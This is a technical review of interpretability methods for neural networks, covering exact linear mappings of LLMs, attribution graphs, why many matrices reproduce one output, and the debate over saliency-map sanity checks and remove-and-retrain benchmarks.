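*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) does this with a standard programming instruction that tells the software to treat chosen quantities as constants when it computes a gradient. The model's predictions stay the same, but the gradient with respect to the embeddings now consists of the matrices J_i, which Golden calls the detached Jacobian. For Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix is 3,072 by 3,072.

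Golden tested six families of open models (Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2), the largest of them a compressed Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The relative error of the reconstructed output was about 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic and 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic. A later version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports errors below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic for models up to Qwen 3 14B. The error of an approximation would not keep shrinking like this as numerical precision increased, so the remaining error is almost certainly due to rounding.

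Multiplying the ordinary gradient by the input gave a result far from the output. Normalisation alone can cause such a large error. Doubling the input of a normalisation layer doesn't change its output, so the layer's gradient in the direction of its input is zero, and gradient times input gives 0 instead of the layer's output, (0.85, 1.13).

Golden then used the singular value decomposition to split each matrix into independent channels. Each channel measures how much of one direction is present in the input and adds a proportional amount of another direction to the output. The stable rank indicates how many channels matter. It is the sum of the squared channel strengths divided by the largest square, so strengths of 10, 2 and 1 give 1.05. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B, so on average one channel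 accounted for nearly all of the total squared strength.

The directions can also be translated into words. Given "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The strongest output directions corresponded to possible next words such as "most" and "first". The input directions corresponded to words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to other words with no clear connection to it. In Qwen 3 14B, the matrices for the early layers produced nothing intelligible. Those from about layer 25 onward produced "bridge", "highway" and "exit", but also "Saddam" and "Mosul".

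The match holds only at the input for which the matrices were computed. Golden writes that a short distance away the matrices "will be extremely different", and calls the model pointwise linear rather than piecewise linear. He argues that the neighbourhood of an embedding hardly matters because real prompts are separate points, with no token between "bridge" and "tunnel". That is reasonable if the aim is to describe one computation. But the matrices for a prompt with "bridge" don't show what the model would have predicted with "tunnel" instead.

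In a pilot test, Golden used the matrices to change what a model writes. He took the matrix from a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt and mixed the result into that layer's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Golden regards this as validation that the matrices capture meaning. However, he gives only one example for each of three models and doesn't compare his method with the simpler, well-known method of adding a fixed vector for the concept.

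### One Matrix to Explain Neural Networks

*OMENN* (One Matrix to Explain Neural Networks), by Wróbel, Janusz and colleagues, had already frozen whole image classifiers, including vision transformers, in 2024. These networks have biases, so the method adds a channel of ones to every position of the input and treats each bias as a weight on that channel. This assigns the bias terms to particular positions in the image, and the finished map adds up to the logit.

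They tested OMENN on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images assembled from known parts such as beaks, wings and tails. Researchers can remove a part and see whether the classifier relied on it. On a vision transformer, OMENN had the highest overall score of the methods compared, just ahead of a version of layer-wise relevance propagation designed for transformers. It did less well on the preservation check, which removes the parts that the map marks as unimportant and tests whether the prediction stays the same.

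On ImageNet, Wróbel and colleagues set random groups of pixels to zero and measured how well the attributions correlated with the resulting logits:

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| OMENN | 0.053 |
| Gradient | 0.032 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.025 |
| Relevance propagation for transformers | 0.022 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.017 |
| Random map | −0.004 |

OMENN had the highest correlation, but at 0.053 it accounts for less than 0.3% of the variation. So although OMENN breaks down the logit exactly, its scores barely predicted the effect of these deletions. The experimental procedure also discards negative contributions, removes outliers and smooths what is left, so the resulting map no longer adds up to the logit.

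### Attribution graphs

A map straight from the prompt to the output doesn't show the steps in between. Researchers at Anthropic freeze the same quantities to recover those steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a model's computation on one prompt as a graph of features, which are internal patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as "the last word was a title".

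Individual neurons in an MLP usually respond to many unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates their output using a large dictionary of features, only around a hundred of which are active at each token. They trained one for an 18-layer research model and one for the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Run on its own, the best substitute for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts.

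For a single prompt they make two corrections. They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each point, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret, and they freeze the attention weights and the normalisation factors. The input to every feature is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

contribution of s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight is the gradient of t's input with respect to s, with the nonlinear parts frozen. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that a feature can still act on a later one through the fixed matrices of an attention head, because freezing turns only the head's softmax into a constant. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had earlier built similar linear graphs from another type of feature.

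In one example, the prompt contains "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path goes through features that promote the word's initial and then reaches a feature for saying "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph doesn't show.

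With the corrections in place, the graph reproduces the model's output exactly, but they warn that this "does not guarantee" that the two use the same mechanisms. The error nodes would produce an exact match even if the transcoder output nothing, because they would then carry everything the MLPs had computed. It is more useful to measure how much influence passes through features instead of error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports an improvement on two such measures. With 360 active features per token, its transcoder scored 0.617 on the stricter measure and 0.902 on the more lenient one, compared with 0.577 and 0.894 for a transcoder that divided the 360 equally among the layers.

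Ameisen and colleagues tested the mechanism itself by intervening on features. When they switched off one feature, the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graph predicted. They also made the same changes in the frozen graph and in the real model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. They think this may be partly because the normalisation factors are frozen in the graph but would adjust to the change in the real model.

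Changing features and measuring the effect gives better evidence than a matching output. But the case studies usually changed several features at once, tried a range of layers and used the one with the largest effect, while the graphs make much finer predictions than such tests can check. I think the tests support the broad steps of a graph, but its individual edges remain hypotheses.

Three 2026 papers by other researchers extend the method. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies it to a version of Gemma 3 that reads images as well as text. *DifFRACT* applies it to the image generator FLUX.1. In a demanding test, transcoders replaced all 32 of the MLPs under study with no error correction, and on 512 prompts the altered generator still produced what the paper considers qualitatively the same images. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* uses the frozen gradient to trace a chosen concept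 inside a model. It describes this gradient as the way a change spreads through a "fixed computation graph", although in the real model the computation would change too.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Attribution graphs leave out the main part of the explanation when a prediction depends mostly on where the model attends. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which shows that the prediction came from the earlier word but not why the model attended to that word rather than another. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model picked out 1945. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which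 this gap makes the graphs "essentially useless".

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of the gap. Before the softmax, an attention score is a product of the vectors at two positions, with a fixed matrix between them:

score = x_qᵀ · W_QK · x_k

If each vector is a sum of features, the attention score is a sum over pairs of features, one from the query position (q) and one from the key position (k). In the "Sally" example, one important feature on the "Sally" token represents the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues removed this feature from the scores of the relevant heads, which make up somewhere between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. Haiku then predicted generic names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

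They had to alter that many heads probably because other heads compensate when some stop attending. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough. So freezing attention can make a model seem to depend more on a particular head than it does.

For the multiple-choice question, they found heads that attend to tokens carrying a "correct answer" feature. They report that weakening this feature on option B and adding it to A or C confirmed the mechanism.

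The method explains the scores but not how positions compete in the softmax, so a reader still has to check by hand why the model ignored the other words. It also builds its graphs from a different type of feature, which makes the contributions through the MLPs nonlinear again. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same question with a different method, ACC++, which looks for the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a particular token. ACC++ needs only one run of the original model and no transcoders.

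### Many matrices reproduce the same output

Exact reconstruction sounds like strong evidence that a linear map is the right explanation. It isn't, because every function has such a map. For any function f and any non-zero input x, take

W(x) = f(x)·xᵀ / ‖x‖²

Since xᵀ·x = ‖x‖², multiplying W(x) by x gives exactly f(x). The formula uses only x and f(x), with no information about how f works.

In the two-gate ReLU network, the output at (2, 1) is 1 and ‖x‖² is 5, so this formula gives the weights (0.4, 0.2) and the contributions 0.8 and 0.2. The contributions satisfy completeness without a bias term. Yet the formula ranks x1 above x2 and gives x1 a positive weight, whereas the effective weights are (−1, 5). In general, feature i receives the contribution f(x)·xi²/‖x‖², so for an image the map shows the squared pixel values, scaled by a constant. For a white digit on a black background, it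 would show a clean digit for any classifier with a positive output, regardless of how the classifier computed that output.

Infinitely many other maps are also exact. Adding to the map any vector at right angles to x leaves the output unchanged, so (0.4, 0.2) + t·(1, −2) works for every t. For a single output number of Llama 3.2 3B and an eight-token prompt, the 24,576 weights have to satisfy only one equation.

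A ReLU network doesn't have this problem because the same weights and bias term must reproduce the network's output throughout a region, and only the effective weights do. At (10, 1), which is in the same region as (2, 1), the formula's weights change to (−0.69, −0.07), while the effective weights are still (−1, 5). A transformer has no such regions, so we can't choose among its maps this way.

The problem affects Golden's other results too. For a prompt of several tokens, the corresponding matrices are

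W_i = y·x_iᵀ / (‖x_0‖² + … + ‖x_k‖²)

Each of these matrices has a stable rank of exactly 1. Its output direction is y, which translates into the words the model is about to predict, and its input direction is the embedding of token i, which translates into that token. So we would see a nearly one-channel matrix linking the prompt to the predicted word even if the matrix contained no information about the computation. Golden's matrices contain more than this, because they also have weaker channels with related words such as "highway". But their low rank and readable main direction can't show that the frozen map is the right one.

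### Evidence that narrows the choice

The best argument for the frozen map is how it is derived. Its matrices come from the weights that the model multiplies by its activations, whereas the formula above can only be used once the answer is known. Requiring a map to be derived this way rules out most alternatives, but not all, because the architecture doesn't always determine what to freeze.

Consider a single SwiGLU unit that computes Swish(x1)·x2. At (1, 2) its output is 0.73·2 = 1.46. Golden's rule freezes the Swish factor, so all the credit goes to x2. We could equally write Swish(x1) as σ(x1)·x1, freeze σ(x1)·x2 and leave x1 as the linear part:

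| What we freeze | Weights | Contribution of x1 | Contribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish(x1) | (0, 0.73) | 0 | 1.46 |
| σ(x1)·x2 | (1.46, 0) | 1.46 | 0 |

Both versions reconstruct the output exactly and come from the unit's own formula. But each leaves blank a feature that the output needs, since setting either input to zero reduces the output to zero. We can find this omission by intervening on the inputs, but not by checking how accurately each version reconstructs the output.

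Researchers who build attribution graphs face a similar choice when they pick a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues compared two on a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then asks about Copenhagen. A transcoder trained separately for each layer gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in succession, while the cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. The cross-layer graph is easier to read, but it cannot show the Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other in the per-layer graph. Both graphs reproduce the output exactly once the error nodes are in place, so researchers have to intervene on those features in the original model to decide between the graphs.

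Researchers can check the weights directly when they know the true answer. Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025), which Golden co-wrote, describes networks that predict a trait from simulated genes, where the simulation sets how much each gene matters. Averaged over the test examples, the networks' effective weights recovered these effects accurately, and averages over combinations of two genes recovered the interactions between them. However, these were ReLU networks without bias terms, for which the ordinary gradient is already exact, and the agreement is for averages over many inputs. A comparable test for the frozen map of a transformer would need a language task designed so that the reason for each answer is known.

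## The view that saliency maps cannot justify trust

Critics suspect that many real saliency maps get their shapes from the image, as maps computed with the formula f(x)·xᵀ/‖x‖² do. A map may look like a bird only because the photograph shows one, and viewers who expect the network to use the bird will take the map as confirmation. These critics argue that a map's appearance is not evidence about the model until someone shows that a different model would produce a different map.

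### Appearance and expectation

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that a striking picture gives people a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it represents the network faithfully. They compare inspecting such pictures to a Rorschach test, in which researchers find their own biases. Researchers may also select the examples that suit them, knowingly or not. Gradient-based saliency methods also tend to emphasise edges, which attract people's attention, so the maps will tend to match human experience even if they contain no information about the model.

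Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to state hypotheses that an experiment could refute. As an example, they refine the vague claim that neurons selective for some feature are "the foundation" of a network's function. Predicting that such neurons exist is testable but weak, since the network might not use them. A strong version predicts that removing neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network spreads the feature over many neurons, and a different prediction that follows from it.

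By this standard, the claim that digit-shaped maps show a network predicting "for the right reasons" is quite vague, because Veness and colleagues don't say what map would count against it. A testable version would be, for example, that the digit shape disappears if the network is trained on shuffled labels. Apart from the input-shift test and some user studies, Leavitt and Morcos rely mainly on experiments of this kind.

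### Randomising the weights and the labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps change when the model does. If a method produces nearly the same map for a trained network and a random one, the map cannot help anyone find faults in the trained network. An edge detector, the extreme case, uses no model or training data, yet its outputs looked strikingly like some saliency maps.

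In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, until all the weights were random, and drew a new map after each step. In a variant, they randomised each layer separately and left the others as trained. They used Inception V3, which they randomised in 17 steps, and smaller networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

In the second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it fitted more than 95% of the shuffled examples. Such a network has to memorise the labels and does no better than chance on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If the map of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on shuffled diagnoses, the map could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

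They measured the similarity of two maps in several ways. They used rank correlation, with both signed and absolute scores, to check whether the maps put the pixels in the same order. For photographs, they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of the maps, and HOG, which compares the directions of local edges.

| Method | Effect of randomising the weights | Verdict |
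|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Passes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Passes |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Fails |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change | Fails |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Object stays visible, signs change | Depends on the measure |

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass so that only positive gradients continue through each ReLU, which gives sharp pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies these pictures by a Grad-CAM map. Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray. The resulting map was almost identical to the one for a network with random weights.

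The plain gradient changed in both tests. In a ReLU network, the gradient equals the effective weights, so these results do not refute the use of effective weights, but they do not strongly support it either. In a linear model, for example, the gradient is the weight vector, so it has to change when the weights do.

Contributions are the doubtful case. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of Inception V3, the maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients still showed a recognisable bird. The maps also still resembled the originals when measured by SSIM, HOG and the rank correlation of absolute values, but the rank correlation of signed values fell to zero almost at once. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) likewise reports that gradient times input showed a bird whichever layer of VGG-19 was random. This happens because the method multiplies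 by the input, which also keeps the background of an MNIST digit blank when the weights are random.

The gradient can also pick up the shape of the image through the gates. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that slides one small random filter over an image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. In a one-dimensional version, the pixels might be 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 and the filter might compute twice the right-hand pixel minus the left-hand one. The filter's outputs are then 5, 5, −3, 1 and 1, so only the gate at the drop in brightness is shut. This gives the four inner pixels effective weights of 1, 2, −1 and 1, whereas in a row of equally bright pixels they would all be 1. The weights describe the calculation correctly, but they reveal the edge without the network having learned anything.

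### Replies to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute some of the failures to the choice of task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a map that highlights the digit may be correct for both a trained network and a random one. In that case, the similarity between the two networks' maps is not evidence of a fault in the method.

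They therefore designed tasks in which the correct maps should differ. In the first, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the incomplete ones. In the second, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network had to identify the digit and another the added shape, and both reached 99% accuracy. In the third, they joined two photographs, for example of an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. On these tasks, the maps from guided backpropagation and the plain gradient clearly differed from those of random networks. On the tasks with two objects, both methods highlighted the relevant one.

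Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation, and that it may be too weak to choose between methods. They support this with example maps rather than similarity scores, though judging maps by eye is safer when the correct answer is known. Their reply supports guided backpropagation as a method more than it supports its maps on ordinary tasks. If a trained network and a random one produce the same map of a digit, that map cannot justify trust in the trained network, even if it is correct for both.

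Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found flaws in the randomization test. SSIM depends on the covariance between two maps, which is zero on average for independent noise. A method that ignored the network and drew new noise each time would therefore get one of the best possible scores. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps them pass. Binder and colleagues also cite an earlier reply in which Sundararajan and Taly showed that integrated gradients pass if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions.

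Another flaw is that randomising the upper layers leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. In a ResNet-34, skip connections carry activations past each group of layers unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer, the 1,000 class scores remained clearly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to dominate even when the weights after them are random. By their theorem, if one group of activations is ten times as strong as another group of the same size, and its total contribution to the next neuron is positive, the weaker group matches that contribution only about 3% of the time. This can justify some similarity after partial randomisation, but less as the randomisation approaches the first layer, because fewer learned features remain.

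Binder and colleagues also compared the methods by replacing the highest-scoring patches of an image with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation predicted the effect on the output better than the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. This is evidence that a method can fail the randomisation test and still find pixels that matter. However, blurring changes an image most where it has edges and texture, so the comparison favours methods that highlight edges and needed an edge detector as a control. Binder and colleagues accept that a map should respond to changes in the model, but they object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation changes the map.

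### Removing pixels and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps find the pixels that carry information. The simplest test is to remove the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far accuracy falls, but accuracy may fall because the network has never seen images with missing pixels. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, a trained ResNet-50's accuracy dropped from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so the altered photographs still contained most of the information.

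Their benchmark, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), therefore trains new networks. It computes a map for every training and test image and replaces the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour. It trains five networks from scratch on the altered images. The lower these networks' accuracy, the better the map ranked the pixels. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes).

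They first tried the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. When they removed features without retraining, a ranking in exactly the wrong order appeared to work, because accuracy fell quickly. When they retrained, accuracy held until the 12 uninformative features were gone and they began removing the informative ones.

The table gives the accuracy of the new networks after the removal of 90% of the pixels:

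| Ranking of pixels | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.7% | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 63.5% | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 59.8% | 75.7% |
| SmoothGrad-squared, from gradients | 11.1% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 10.4% | 9.2% | 15.7% |

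Removing the pixels with the highest gradients did less damage than removing random ones. SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad both compute the gradient for 15 noisy copies of each image. SmoothGrad-squared averages the squares of these gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance. Both did far better than chance, but ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients without squaring them, did not.

Gradients did poorly partly because the ranking kept their signs. In the table, a pixel with a large negative gradient ranks among the least important, although changing it would strongly affect the output. Squared gradients, which give the same ranking as absolute values, did slightly better than random when Hooker and colleagues tested them. This is the fairer test of the maps of Simonyan and colleagues, which use absolute values, but the result still gives practitioners little reason to rank pixels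 by gradient.

A more basic objection is that the retrained network is a different model. Suppose a network recognises a bird by its beak alone, and a map correctly highlights the beak. If the beak is removed, a new network can learn to recognise the bird by its feet, so accuracy hardly falls and the correct map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem of redundant features. They answer that a drop in accuracy makes it very likely that the original network found the removed pixels informative, and that testing several levels of removal should reveal redundancy as a sudden drop at high levels. This answer supports good scores better than bad ones, so it remains unclear whether the gradient's poor score means that its maps are wrong.

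The good scores are open to doubt for another reason. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed 90% of the pixels from photographs of birds without using any network to choose them. Retrained networks reached 62.0% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but 5.3% when they formed one solid rectangle. The benchmark therefore gives better scores to maps that mark connected areas for removal, whether or not these areas matter to the original model.

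Blurring a finished map also makes the removed areas more connected. Blurring cannot add information about the network, but it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons. On ROAD, a variant of the benchmark designed to reduce such confounding, it improved the score in 78 of 81. This effect probably accounts for some of the success of SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tend to remove whole objects. It may also explain part of the gradient's failure, because gradient maps are usually grainy.

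Song and colleagues also prove that a map can score higher after losing all information about the model. In their example, an image has two pixels and the label always equals the first. A map that highlights the first pixel for every model scores perfectly. A map that highlights whichever pixel a particular model relies on more scores worse, because some models rely more on the second. The benchmark therefore measures which pixels predict the label, and a given network may use different ones.

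### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the randomisation test, mostly as a minimum requirement. Sarpong and Commey call it necessary but not sufficient. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports it only as a complementary diagnostic because of the shortcomings Binder and colleagues found. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM for the same reason.

Whether a saliency map passes a randomisation test can still depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised all the parameters of an image classifier with a built-in saliency map. The new map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which suggests almost no change, but the top 10% of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance. The cosine similarity was high because both maps were smooth and had no negative values.

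Grad-CAM can pass such a test and still highlight parts of an image that the network cannot use. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, a 2025 conference paper by Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, presented a version of VGG-16 that cannot use the bottom 24% of an image, because the weights leading from that area are fixed at zero. The network's top five predictions still included the correct label for 87% of ImageNet photographs. In two sets of test images, Grad-CAM placed about 22% of its map, measured by vector length, in the unused area. It makes this mistake because it multiplies each feature map by a single weight, even at positions that later layers do not use. Effective weights avoid the mistake because a pixel with no open path to the output has a weight of zero.

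Tests that remove pixels have no settled procedure either. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, considers visual inspection insufficient but warns that removal tests depend on design choices such as the size of the removed areas, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks the predicted class or the correct one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the criticism beyond saliency maps. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people while it lay in a brain scanner. The standard analysis of the time found brain activity related to the people's emotions. The paper cites several methods of interpreting networks that can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends repeating every analysis on a randomised network but considers this "a low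 bar". The harder problem is that incompatible explanations can fit the same behaviour equally well, just as many different matrices can exactly reproduce one transformer output.

### Controls for the digit maps

The digit maps of Veness and colleagues show effective weights, so they belong with the plain gradient, which passed the randomisation tests. For a gated linear network, however, randomising all the weights would be almost useless as a test. The untrained network gives a uniform grey map and random weights give noise, so a digit-shaped map would differ from both whatever its value as an explanation. These controls would be more informative:

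| Control | If the digit shape remains or the maps match | If the shape disappears or the maps differ |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise only the upper layers | The first layer alone can produce the shape | The shape also depends on the upper layers |
| Train on shuffled labels | The shape is no evidence that the network learned to recognise digits | The map depends on the labels, though perhaps not on the right strokes |
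| Compare the map with the average training image of its class | The map may show little more than a class average | The network adds something, which needs a further test |
| Add a shape to each digit, and train one network on the digits and another on the shapes | The map reflects the image, not the task | If each map highlights the object its network needs, the claim about right reasons gains real support |

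Training on shuffled labels could plausibly leave the digit's shape in the saliency map, because the first-layer weights would still be built from training images. A network shown a 3 may use weights built largely from other 3s, even if the labels were meaningless. Adebayo and colleagues also required the network to memorise the shuffled labels, and a single pass through the data might be too short for that. Researchers would then need to report how well the network fitted the shuffled labels, because a change in the map might only reflect weaker training.

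Remove-and-retrain would take little computation here because a gated linear network can learn in one pass. Researchers could reuse the original random gates so that only the learned weights would differ between the two networks. This would reduce the objection that retraining studies a different model, although the altered images might fall on different sides of the gates' boundaries. The comparison should include random patches that are as connected as the strokes in the maps. If removing the highlighted strokes lowered accuracy no more than removing such patches, either the highlighted pixels would not be especially informative or the remaining strokes would be enough to identify the digit. If it lowered accuracy much more, the highlighted strokes would carry information about the digit, but researchers would still need to change the original network's inputs without retraining it to show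 that it used those strokes.

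## Whether the map predicts what happens when the input changes

The most direct test of a saliency map is to change the input and run the same network again. Linear maps suit this test because they imply a definite number. At (2, 1) in the two-gate ReLU network f = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − 3·ReLU(x1 − x2), the linear map wrongly predicts that setting x1 to zero raises the output. Lowering x1 in steps, with x2 fixed at 1, shows where the prediction goes wrong:

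| x1 | Output predicted by the linear map | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 |

The prediction is exact until x1 falls to 1, where the second gate closes. Below that point, the output falls by 2 for every unit that x1 falls, while the linear map predicts a rise of 1, so the error grows by 3 per unit. The error starts from zero at the boundary because a ReLU network's output never jumps, but in a gated linear network it can be large as soon as the input crosses a boundary. A map's accuracy therefore depends on how far away the boundaries are and how much the output or the weights change there.

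### How far the linear map reaches around real data

The distance from an input to the nearest boundary is the smallest ratio, over all units, of the size of a unit's weighted sum to the length of that sum's gradient. At (2, 1), the second gate receives 1 and its gradient is (1, −1), which has length 1.41, so its boundary is 0.71 away. The first gate receives 2, and its boundary is 1.41 away. The linear formula at (2, 1) is therefore exact for every change shorter than 0.71, in any direction.

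*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* applied this formula to networks that reached 95% to 98% accuracy on MNIST digits. Throughout training, the average distance stayed roughly between 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of units. For a network with 192 units, that is 0.002 to 0.008. Individual distances varied over many orders of magnitude. The regions grew early in training and then shrank again. A speculative explanation in the paper is that the network first learns general patterns and then fits individual examples.

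These distances are so short that *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) tries to lengthen them through training. It adds a penalty to the training loss that grows when a unit's weighted sum is close to zero or has a long gradient, since the formula shows that both bring a boundary closer. The penalty requires the gradient of every unit, which normally takes one backward pass per unit. Lee and colleagues instead hold the gates fixed, which makes the network linear, and get the gradients by passing one test input per pixel through it, plus an input of zeros. When they also sampled only a few pixels, a training step took a little over twice as long as usual.

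On MNIST the penalty worked well:

| Training | Accuracy | Median distance to nearest boundary | Median smallest one-pixel change that reaches a boundary | Regions containing the 10,000 test digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 0.0053 | 10,000 |
| With penalty | 98% | 0.0092 | 0.0530 | 9,986 |
| With penalty, other settings | 97% | 0.0297 | 0.1593 | 8,523 |

If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 256 grey levels, 0.0053 is less than two levels. So for half of the test digits, an invisible change to one well-chosen pixel of the ordinary network's input is enough to reach a boundary. Setting a white pixel to black is a change of 1, which is far outside the range where the linear map is guaranteed to hold, even after the special training.

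Larger regions also have a drawback. In the network with 97% accuracy, some regions contained similar-looking digits of different classes, such as a 1 and a 7. Two digits in the same region have the same map of effective weights, so the map cannot show why the network labeled them differently.

The benefit was much smaller in a more realistic network. Lee and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on photographs of 256 kinds of object. Calculating the distances took too much computation, so they measured how much the gradient changed when they made small random changes to the image. The median change fell by only 6%, from 777 to 732, with no loss of accuracy.

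A map can still predict well when the nearest boundary is close. In a large network, flipping one gate may hardly change the effective weights, and the linear map can remain a good approximation over many regions. The guarantee ends at the nearest boundary, and measuring the error beyond it requires comparing predicted and actual outputs.

### How training moves the boundaries

For very small networks, researchers can count every region. In *AffineLens*, Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026) start with the region around one point, find its boundaries by solving a series of linear optimisation problems, and cross into each neighbouring region until they find no new ones. They trained networks with a single layer of 64 units on 200 examples and counted the regions in the box where each input lies between −1 and 1. There were 742 regions with two inputs, 15,800 with three and 2,149,855 with five. At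 least 99.99% of the regions in the five-input network therefore contained no training example, so no data directly determined the weights there.

In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the number of regions rose during training. A network with four residual connections had 5,658 regions after 100 passes through the data and 21,263 after 5,000. They acknowledge that the number grows too fast to count exactly in large networks or with many inputs.

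Theory does not fill this gap for images. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that before training the average number of gate patterns is at most the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, however deep the network is. This limit is strong when there are only a few inputs, but for 192 units and 784 pixels it is 192^784, far more than the 2^192 combinations of open and shut gates possible with 192 units.

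A count over a whole box also reveals little about where the data lie. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, looked only at small neighbourhoods around real images. For each image they chose 25 random directions, took a short step forwards and backwards along each, and counted the units whose gates differed between any two of the resulting points. They call this count the local complexity.

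In most of the networks Humayun and colleagues trained, the density of linear regions around the data went through three phases. It fell at first, rose until the network had fitted its training examples, and fell again much later, after accuracy on new images had levelled off. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* reports that regions grew early in training and shrank later, which matches the first two phases. In a network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, the last phase began after about 10,000 training steps. Humayun and colleagues then computed the exact regions on a plane through three training digits. The region boundaries had moved away from the digits and gathered along the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes.

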